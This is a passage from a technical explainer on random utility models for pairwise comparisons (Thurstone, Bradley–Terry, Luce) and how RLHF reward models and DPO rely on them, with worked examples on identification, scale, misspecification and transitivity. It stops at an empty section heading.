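# Pairwise comparisons and random utility models: what choices between two options reveal about human values

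## Random utility models and how AI training uses them

A random utility model is a mathematical model of choice. It gives each option a value, or utility, that is partly fixed and partly random, and assumes that a person picks the option with the highest value at the moment of choosing. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed these models over the twentieth century to measure things from records of choices, such as how good a sample of handwriting looks or how much commuters mind a slow bus. AI companies now use the same models to turn people's judgements of chatbot answers into numbers for training. Most of those judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and names the better one.

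Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback. In February 2025, the chatbots Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT were each asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets, and the other wrote looser lines about a bowl of curved glass. Unlike a sum, a poem has no correct answer, so the evidence about quality has to come from which poem people like. Suppose one reader picks the couplets.

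When a reader chooses a poem in couplets over another poem, her choice shows only that she put the couplets first on this occasion. She may love them, or she may have found the two poems nearly equal and could easily pick the other one tomorrow. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that people facing the same options again do not always choose the same way, even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. Theorists therefore work with a choice probability, which is the share of times an option would be chosen from a given set, called the menu, if the choice could be repeated without limit. A pairwise comparison has a menu of two.

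A random utility model explains choice probabilities by writing the value of option $i$ as

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the fixed part and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random part, or noise. The person takes the option with the largest $U_i$ on the menu, so the probability of choosing $i$ is the probability that $U_i$ comes out above every rival. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, state the definition more generally, as one random list of utilities covering all the options, from which the person takes the best of whatever is available. This definition leaves a lot open. The noise can have any shape, and the noise in two options can rise and fall together. The standard models come from settling those two matters in a convenient way.

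### Three formulas and where they came from

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions and gives different verdicts. He supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, and that the reaction fluctuates around a most common value. He declined to guess whether it was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". On his scale the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest of his five cases the fluctuations are also equally wide for every specimen and independent of one another, which gives the Thurstone (or probit) model:

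$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent noise terms has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. If the couplets' utility is one unit higher, the formula gives $\Phi(0.707)$, so the reader picks them about 76% of the time.

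The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess that Zermelo published in 1928 and that Bradley and Terry, unaware of it, repeated in 1952. In its usual modern form it reads

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

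If $A$'s utility is one unit higher than $B$'s, the probability of choosing $A$ is now $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing $A$ (the logarithm of the ratio of $A$'s probability to $B$'s) equal the difference in utility. For choices between two options, the two models differ only in their link function, the curve that turns a utility difference into a probability.

Most of the gap between 76% and 73% comes from the two formulas using different units. A fairer comparison starts from the same observed choices. Suppose people choose $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along the chain, so people should choose $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 89%. Differences this small are hard to see in data, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

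Menus larger than two need a further rule. The psychologist Duncan Luce supplied one in 1959 with his choice axiom: removing options from a menu leaves the relative chances of the remaining ones unchanged. As Hamilton and colleagues show, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight and people choose it in proportion to that weight. With $e^{u_i}$ as the weight and a menu of two, this is Bradley–Terry again. The Plackett–Luce model carries the rule over to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and so on:

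$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}}$$

With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the first factor is 0.67 and the second is 0.73. The person therefore gives the order $A$, $B$, $C$ about 49% of the time, and the other five orders make up the rest.

*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959; published in book form in 1960) replaces random utilities with random orderings. A person draws a complete ranking of the options and chooses the highest-ranked one available. When ties never occur, the two descriptions produce the same choice probabilities, so choices from menus give no information about the utilities beyond the orderings they produce.

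Economists took up the idea through Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 work on choices such as car, bus or subway later earned him a share of the economics prize. The background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website sets out his derivation. Each option gets independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Option $A$ beats $B$ when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $u_A - u_B$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows exactly the logistic curve $\sigma$, so $A$ beats $B$ with probability $\sigma(u_A - u_B)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the same noise gives Luce's rule when there are more than two options.

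That derivation depends heavily on the noise being independent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues repeat a classic example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Half the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and people who compare red buses from two manufacturers also split evenly. Every pair is a tie, so Luce's rule assigns a third of the riders to each of the three buses, two red and one blue. Two thirds of the population then ends up on a red bus, although only half prefers red. The mistake comes from treating the two red buses as unrelated, when anyone who likes one is likely to like the other. A random utility model with correlated noise can handle this case, unlike the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas.

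### Whose randomness it is

At least two different situations can produce the result that "the person picks the couplets 73% of the time." Every reader might waver, choosing the couplets on about 73 occasions out of 100. Or 73% of readers might always choose the couplets while the other 27% always choose the looser poem. The randomness in the first case is momentary noise within a person. The second case is heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people, and it looks random only because the analyst doesn't know which reader will come next.

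Both readings are old. Thurstone built his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, then extended it to a group in which each judge sees each pair once. The normal distribution was part of how he defined the scale for one observer, but for a group it became an assumption about the world. He thought this assumption safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. According to the Nobel Prize paper, psychologists had treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the researcher hasn't observed about people and options.

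The formulas are the same whether $\varepsilon_i$ stands for a passing mood or a lifelong taste, and $\sigma(1)$ is 73% in either case. Asking the same person the same question twice can distinguish the two. If every reader independently picks the higher-scoring option with 73% probability each time, two answers from one reader agree about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). If readers differ from one another but never waver, each reader's two answers always agree. Real populations presumably contain both kinds of variation.

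The difference matters to anyone who acts on the number. A chatbot that always writes couplets suits the waverers fairly well, since each of them leans toward couplets, but in the divided population it gives more than a quarter of readers the poem they would never choose.

### What "identified" means

An analyst may fail to learn something from comparisons for two different reasons. One is too little data. If seven out of ten readers choose the couplets, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With ten thousand readers, the margin of error falls below one percentage point.

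The other obstacle remains however many readers answer. Suppose we had unlimited unlinked comparisons, meaning comparisons with no record of which answers came from the same person. We could calculate the 73% exactly, but we still couldn't tell whether readers waver or disagree with each other, because both populations would produce the same data. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Here the choice probability is identified, but the source of the randomness is not. Identifying the source requires a different kind of data, such as repeated answers from the same people, or a further assumption.

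The clause about assumptions is easy to skip over. Take the utility difference between the two poems. Under the Bradley–Terry link, a share of 73% identifies it as 1.0. Under Thurstone's link the same share identifies it as 0.87, in that model's own unit. The data contribute the 73%, and the step from there to a utility comes from the link function that the analyst chose. (Neither model identifies the separate utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, since raising both by the same amount changes no choice.)

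People who write about AI training sometimes confuse the two obstacles. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that when annotators differ and give only pairwise preferences, the underlying distribution of preferences "is not identifiable from finite data". The word "finite" suggests that a bigger dataset might fix the problem, but it wouldn't. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues treat the two obstacles separately. They first work out which kinds of answers would determine their model if every choice probability were known exactly, and then count how many answers are needed to estimate it to a given accuracy.

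### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought random utility models into AI. In the standard version that Raheja and Pochhi describe, developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. This starting model is called the reference model. They then collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and use the reward model to adjust the language model.

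A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. The developers want scores that would have predicted the human choices, and the formula they use for the prediction is Bradley–Terry. For a comparison in which the annotator chose answer $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

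The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if the rejected answer does. The resulting correction to the network's scores is nearly three times as large in the second case. If many annotators judge the same pair and 73% choose the couplets, the average loss is lowest when the couplets lead by about one point, because the predicted probability then matches the observed share. The reward is therefore a Bradley–Terry utility. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as the backbone of reward modelling, and adds that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even where annotators gave finer judgements.

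The meaning of the fitted scores depends on whether the assumption holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the true choice probabilities, then minimising this loss with unlimited data recovers those probabilities for the pairs that people actually compare. If no such scores exist, training still returns the best available Bradley–Terry approximation, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A developer who sees only the finished scores can't tell which of the two situations applies.

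Next the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. They don't chase the score without limit, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and a chatbot can learn to exploit its errors. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the starting model. The training objective is to make

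$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

as large as possible. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavy it is. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal chatbot keeps the starting model's habits and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

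The goldfish poems show how much the trained chatbot's output depends on $\beta$, even when the human data are identical. Suppose that the starting model writes only these two poems, equally often, and that the reward for the couplets is one point higher. At $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot writes the couplets 73% of the time, which matches the share of human annotators who chose them. At $\beta = 0.5$, it writes them 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of the couplets are about 22,000 to one, so the chatbot almost never writes the poem that 27% of annotators chose.

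Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and its central step fits into three lines. Call the chosen answer $A$ and the rejected one $B$, and leave the prompt out of the notation, since both answers respond to the same one. Solve the equation for $\pi^*$ to get the reward of $A$ (the reward of $B$ has the same form), put both rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, and simplify:

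$$r_A = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \beta \log Z$$

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ cancels because it depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers. This leaves only the probabilities from the chatbot and the starting model. Developers can therefore use minus the logarithm of the last line as a loss and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this removes the reward-modelling stage and the reinforcement learning, which makes the method much simpler to implement.

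The second of those lines is the Bradley–Terry model, unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi describe RLHF as making two approximations. It assumes that pairwise choices reduce to a score for each answer, and it relies on the reward model to score new answers sensibly. They say DPO removes the second approximation and keeps the first. Their claim about the second seems generous, since *Direct Preference Optimization* lists as an open question how well the method handles material unlike its training data. They are plainly right that DPO keeps the first, so both methods make the same assumption about what a human choice means. Researchers still disagree about which method trains the better chatbot, but that dispute concerns optimization and the coverage of the data.

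In both cases the data is a list of pairs with a winner marked in each. A developer might hope to learn from it which answer is better, by how much, for whom, and why people differ. A reward model estimates the first two through the sign and size of the difference between two scores. It can't represent the last two, because the inputs to $r(x,y)$ are a prompt and an answer, with nothing about the person who judged them.

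## The zero, unit and noise shape of a fitted utility scale

Suppose a reward model scores the couplets at 3.2 and the looser poem at 2.2. People's answers determine only part of these scores. We can see which part by assuming, for now, that all readers share one utility scale, so that their answers differ only through momentary noise.

A reader picks $A$ over $B$ when $u_A - u_B > \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. As Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, point out, an analyst can add any constant $c$ to all the utilities, and multiply utilities and noise together by any positive $k$, without changing the outcome:

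$$(k u_A + c) - (k u_B + c) > k(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

The constant $c$ cancels and the factor $k$ multiplies both sides, so every choice stays the same. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal $c$ or $k$.

Because $c$ is free, the scale has no natural zero. A score of 3.2 means nothing on its own, and only the one-point gap between the poems affects the predicted probability. The factor $k$ concerns the unit. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, include the width of the noise, $s$, explicitly, so the Bradley–Terry probability becomes $\sigma((u_A - u_B)/s)$. A gap of 1 with noise of width 1 gives the same probability, 73%, as a gap of 10 with noise of width 10. The usual formula sets $s = 1$ by convention, so a fitted gap measures utility in units of the noise width.

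This matters when someone compares two fits. If a group of poets picks the couplets 88% of the time and a group of schoolchildren picks them 73% of the time, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1. The poets may see twice as large a difference between the poems, or they may see the same difference and waver half as much. (Whether either gap measures how much the choice matters to anyone is a further question.)

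### A separate zero for every prompt

In RLHF the zero is much less constrained, because annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 points to both goldfish poems and subtracting 40 from both answers to a question about tax changes neither the gap within each pair nor the training loss. A developer can add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward $r(x,y)$ without changing the loss.

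This sounds alarming, since the reward model then drives the training of the chatbot. But *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that rewards differing only by such an $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal chatbot. Put the altered reward into the formula for the ideal chatbot:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta} = e^{f(x)/\beta} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

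The extra factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The same conclusion follows from the training objective, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes as an average over a fixed distribution of prompts. Training changes only the answers, so $f(x)$ adds the same amount to the average reward whatever the chatbot writes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) has the same result for a form of training that rewards varied output.

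The constants do matter to a developer who compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 2, or by using average scores to find the prompts that the chatbot handles worst. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the constants, but comparisons across prompts would. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to answers to the same prompt.

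The unit, however, does matter. Doubling all the rewards while leaving $\beta$ alone has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which raised the share of couplets from 73% to 88% in the two-poem example. Under a KL penalty, two reward models that put all answers in the same order can therefore produce different chatbots. This complicates Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

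### What the assumed curve supplies

Suppose people choose $A$ over $B$ 75% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 75% of the time, and nobody has compared $A$ with $C$. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, write out the rule that any model based on utility differences must follow here. Convert each known probability into a gap, add the gaps, and convert the sum back into a probability. With $g$ as the link function,

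$$P(A \text{ over } C) = g\big(g^{-1}(0.75) + g^{-1}(0.75)\big)$$

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Three models fitted to these same data predict different rates of choosing A over C. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds and predicts 90%, and Thurstone's curve gives about 91%. A linear link, in which the probability is one half plus the utility gap, up to a maximum of 1, predicts 100%, because each gap is 0.25 and the two add up to 0.5.

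Data on the third pair would quickly rule out the linear link, since a single reader who picks $C$ over $A$ refutes it. Telling Bradley–Terry from Thurstone would take much more data. An analyst who already knew both 75% figures exactly would need about 5,000 comparisons of $A$ with $C$ to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% from 91% at the 5% significance level. If she had to estimate all three shares, she would need more than 10,000 comparisons of each pair.

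The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range but separate further out. In a chain of five options where each is preferred to the next 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that the last option beats the first about once in 82 comparisons, and Thurstone predicts about once in 290. This difference matters to a developer who worries about rare choices.

The curve also affects the relative sizes of gaps, which don't depend on the zero or unit. Suppose people prefer one poem to a plain version 75% of the time and a second poem to the same plain version 90% of the time. The second poem's advantage over the plain version is exactly twice the first's under Bradley–Terry, 1.9 times under Thurstone and 1.6 times under the linear link.

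### Options that nobody compares

Some options are not linked by any chain of comparisons. If annotators compare $A$ with $B$ and $C$ with $D$, but never compare across the pairs, then adding 100 to the utilities of both $A$ and $B$ changes no prediction about the comparisons they make, so the two pairs have no common scale. Li and Xu use a comparison graph, in which each option is a point and a line joins any two options that someone has compared. If the options have no other known features, each connected piece of the graph has its own free constant. The prompt-specific constants in RLHF arise this way, because annotators don't compare answers to different prompts.

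AI training data are more fragmented than that. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a chatbot arena, where people vote between whole chatbots. In one such arena, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares a given answer with one other answer, once. $N$ answers therefore yield $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. If each answer is scored separately, the dataset consists of isolated pairs, and even the choice probability within each pair is unknown.

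Reward models work anyway because answers share features. A network reads each prompt and answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and computes the score from that. Li and Xu give a small example of how this can restore a common scale. Adapted to poems, it has two features, rhyme and humour, and assumes that each adds a fixed amount to a poem's utility. Annotators compare a poem that has both features with a poem that has neither, and they compare a poem that only rhymes with a poem that is only funny. The graph is in two pieces. Suppose the poem with both features wins 88% of the time, a gap of 2, and the rhyming poem beats the funny one 73% of the time, a gap of 1. Then

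$$w_{\text{rhyme}} + w_{\text{humour}} = 2, \qquad w_{\text{rhyme}} - w_{\text{humour}} = 1$$

so rhyme is worth 1.5 and humour 0.5. All four poems now sit on one scale, and the model predicts that the poem with both features beats the merely rhyming one 62% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

The common scale depends on the assumption that each feature adds the same utility regardless of the others. If humour is worth more in a poem that rhymes, we can't detect that from these two comparisons, and the 62% is wrong. Features also can't remove the prompt-specific constants. Prompt length, for instance, is the same for both answers, so its weight cancels out of every within-prompt comparison.

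Features help only if the compared pairs vary in the right ways. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study utilities that are weighted sums of features. They prove that when the analyst doesn't choose the pairs, no method can guarantee good estimates of the weights from a manageable number of answers, even if the answers contain no noise. Such a guarantee becomes possible under stronger assumptions about the noise and the spread of the pairs, or when the analyst can choose which pairs to ask about. Error-free answers give only the order of two options, while the frequency of errors lets an analyst who knows the shape of the noise estimate the size of the gap between them.

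Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connectivity to neural networks. By their measure, connectivity is low if two scoring rules can give nearly the same gaps between options in the training comparisons but different answers to the questions the developer cares about, because the data hardly distinguish such rules. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

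| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Typical reward gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, while the test set contains general requests. That mismatch is consistent with the low connectivity, but there are only four datasets and the ordering isn't perfect. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

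### Near-certain choices

Under Bradley–Terry, the utility gap between two options equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. A choice probability of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, which is 1.5 times as large even though the probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. Moving from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04 to the gap.

A modest sample can't locate a gap in this region. If the favoured option's true chance of being chosen were 99%, a hundred comparisons would produce no upsets 37% of the time, and if it were 99.9%, they would produce none 90% of the time. A unanimous result also has no finite Bradley–Terry estimate, since a larger gap always fits slightly better. Li and Xu discuss the general version of this problem, which statisticians call separation. The common remedy is to penalise large values, but the size of the estimated gap then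 depends largely on the strength of the penalty. Reward modelling has the same problem when a pair has only one verdict, since the result is then necessarily unanimous. A sufficiently flexible network can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps, so their size depends partly on when training stops.

Sun and colleagues derive an error bound that supports the same conclusion. Converting an error in a probability $p$ into an error in the reward gap means dividing by roughly $p(1-p)$, which multiplies the error by 4 at 50%, by about 100 at 99% and by about 1,000 at 99.9%. They conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality. Pukdee and colleagues, however, find that larger gaps make learning easier. In their simulations, spreading out the true scores without changing their order improved accuracy, especially when data were scarce. The two findings are compatible because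 Pukdee and colleagues count a prediction as correct whenever it gets the order right, and large gaps make the order easier to learn even though they make the size of the gap harder to estimate.

The model uses these imprecise gaps to predict other choices, so errors in the gaps carry over to the predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which people choose $A$ over $B$ 99% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 2% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that $A$ beats $C$ 67% of the time. Now suppose that two training runs reproduce the first figure slightly wrongly, one as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. The first run predicts that $A$ beats $C$ 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula), while the second predicts an even split. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that any smooth, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 1 at its ends allows arbitrarily large swings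 of this kind.

To check whether real chatbots behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One pair had a 99% preference, the preference for a second pair varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the third pair never appeared in training. They asked each trained chatbot about its preferences 200 times. As the second preference changed, the chatbots went from almost never choosing a given animal in the unseen pair to almost always choosing it, often over a small part of the range. Some of the jumps came where the theory didn't predict them, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to the chatbot's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization. The experiment therefore supports the general worry better than it supports the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that a developer may have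 to choose between representing very strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions on other pairs stable.

### When no set of scores fits

Pukdee and colleagues ask what happens when the assumed curve is wrong, and they begin with the data alone. For each pair of answers that annotators compare, the preference probability is the share of those comparisons that each answer wins. This share is a property of the dataset, whether or not utilities exist.

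Bradley–Terry scores reproduce these probabilities exactly under one condition. There must be a positive weight $h$ for each answer such that, for every compared pair,

$$\frac{\text{how often } A \text{ beats } B}{\text{how often } B \text{ beats } A} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

The scores are then the logarithms of the weights. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ 75% of the time, and $B$ to $C$ 75% of the time, the weights must be in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, so people should choose $A$ over $C$ 90% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and no weights fit all three percentages. These preferences still form a consistent ranking, but they don't follow the logistic curve.

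Training then returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, in which, as Pukdee and colleagues show, each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it. The effect is easy to compute for the example, where the true figures are 75%, 75% and 80%:

| How often annotators compare the pairs | Fitted $A$ over $B$, and $B$ over $C$ | Fitted $A$ over $C$ | Fitted gap between $A$ and $C$ |
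|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 70% | 85% | 1.72 |
| $A$ with $C$ ten times as often as the others | 67% | 81% | 1.44 |
| $A$ with $C$ a tenth as often as the others | 74% | 89% | 2.10 |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row, but the gap between $A$ and $C$ changes by almost half because the annotators compared different pairs.

More data won't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that violate the condition and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The scores steadily converged on the best approximation, as they did for preferences that met it. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the Bradley–Terry model was true.

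They also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the condition, which is to draw the winner from one source and the loser independently from another. Suppose a strong chatbot writes all the winning poems, 60% of them couplets and the rest looser verse, and a weak chatbot writes all the losing ones, 20% of them couplets. Couplets beat looser verse in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of the records and lose to it in $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$, a ratio of 6. The weight of each kind of poem is its share among winners divided by its share among losers, which is 3 for couplets and 0.5 for looser verse. The model fits perfectly, with a gap of $\log 6$, or about 1.8, between the two scores. But no reader has judged anything, and the score only measures how much more typical a poem is of one chatbot than of the other, so a perfect fit is poor evidence that the scores measure human preferences.

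Conversely, any set of Bradley–Terry probabilities could have come from independently drawn winners and losers, but the actual records need not have. Even if annotators judge randomly chosen pairs exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, the winners and losers in the records are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong dependence between them as a warning sign, and give the example of a winning answer made by editing the losing one. The warning seems justified in that case, because if the edited version always beats its draft, no finite utility gap can reproduce that win rate.

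Testing the condition directly would be better, but that requires comparisons that form a loop, as $A$, $B$ and $C$ do above. If each answer appears in only one pair, there are no loops, and separate scores for the answers can match any probabilities strictly between 0 and 100%. Evidence of a bad fit can then come only through the shared features.

### Letting covariates draw the curve

Some statisticians estimate the curve instead of assuming it. Song and colleagues do this using covariates, measured circumstances that also affect the choice, such as home advantage in basketball. Their method is called semiparametric because it keeps the utilities without assuming a shape for the noise.

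Suppose we offer each reader a small bonus for choosing one of the two poems, either the couplets or the looser poem, and vary the amount continuously from reader to reader. If $b$ is the bonus for the couplets (negative when it favours the other poem), the share who choose them is $F(u_A - u_B + b)$, where $F$ is the unknown curve. Plotting the share against $b$ traces out $F$. If readers split evenly when the looser poem carries a bonus of 40 cents, the couplets are ahead by 40 cents. The bonus also sets the unit of the scale, which the width of the noise set before.

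The method assumes that at least one covariate varies continuously and pushes choices in a known direction. The noise must be symmetric and unrelated to the covariates, so the size of the bonus can't make readers more careless. The covariate must also range widely enough. Song and colleagues construct a case in which it takes values only between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2, while the noise and the utility gap never exceed 1. In the example, every reader would then choose the answer that pays more, and any gap between 0 and 1 would fit the data equally well. Their guarantees also require every item to be compared with every other item, which happens with teams in a league but not with chatbot answers.

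Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the approach to language models and warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the trained chatbot. Kallus leaves the link unrestricted and trains the chatbot directly, so there is no need to determine a utility scale. Instead of assuming a particular link, Kallus assumes that the family of chatbots under consideration contains the best one. The choice probability then depends on the two answers only through a single number computed from the chatbot's probabilities, and the curve from that number to the choice probability can take any shape.

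## Which patterns of pairwise choices a random utility model can produce

An analyst who doubts the Bradley–Terry curve can estimate a different one from the data, but every model of that kind still puts all the options on one shared utility scale. A general random utility model assumes only that each choice follows a ranking of the options, drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. With two options, the model allows any choice share from 0 to 100%. With three, it rules out some combinations of pairwise choice shares.

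*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports a useful test case, an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time.

### Degrees of transitivity

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, she also prefers $A$ to $C$. Because a person may choose differently when offered the same pair again, researchers use three versions of this condition for choice probabilities. Each applies when $A$ is chosen over $B$ at least half the time and $B$ is chosen over $C$ at least half the time.

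- Weak stochastic transitivity: $A$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $C$.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: $A$ beats $C$ at least as often as the smaller of the other two shares.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: $A$ beats $C$ at least as often as the larger of the other two shares.

The snack choices satisfy the weak and moderate conditions, because 61% is above both 50% and 58%. They violate the strong condition, because 61% is below 84%.

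Bradley–Terry demands more than any of these. Its odds must multiply to 1 around any cycle:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} \times \frac{P(B \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } B)} \times \frac{P(C \text{ over } A)}{P(A \text{ over } C)} = e^{u_A-u_B}\, e^{u_B-u_C}\, e^{u_C-u_A} = 1$$

For the snacks, the product is 4.6. Given the first two shares, Bradley–Terry predicts that people choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time.

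If the snack percentages are accurate, no model with one utility scale and noise that is independent across options and identically distributed can fit them, whatever curve it uses. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) consider this kind of noise in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. The difference between two noise terms has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, so the option with the higher fixed utility is chosen more than half the time, which gives weak transitivity. Strong transitivity also follows, because the gap between $A$ and $C$ is at least as large as either of the two gaps that make it up, and a larger gap means a larger share.

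Correlated noise can make choices between some pairs more consistent than choices between others, even when the utility gaps are the same. KitKat and M&M's are both chocolate, so a passing craving for chocolate raises both values and cancels out when someone compares them. Choices between the two will therefore be more consistent than choices between KitKat and Fruit Snacks with the same utility gap. Si describes models that divide each utility gap by a number for how hard the two options are to compare. If these difficulties behave like distances, so that among any three options no pair's difficulty exceeds the sum of the other two, the choices satisfy moderate transitivity. If the difficulties can take any values, only weak transitivity is guaranteed.

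Jointly normal noise never breaks weak transitivity, however the noise terms are correlated (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, *Transitivity of Preferences*, 2011). The difference between two jointly normal values is symmetric around its average, so the option with the higher average is chosen more than half the time. Because averages can be ranked from highest to lowest, these majority choices can't form a cycle.

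### Majorities that go in a circle

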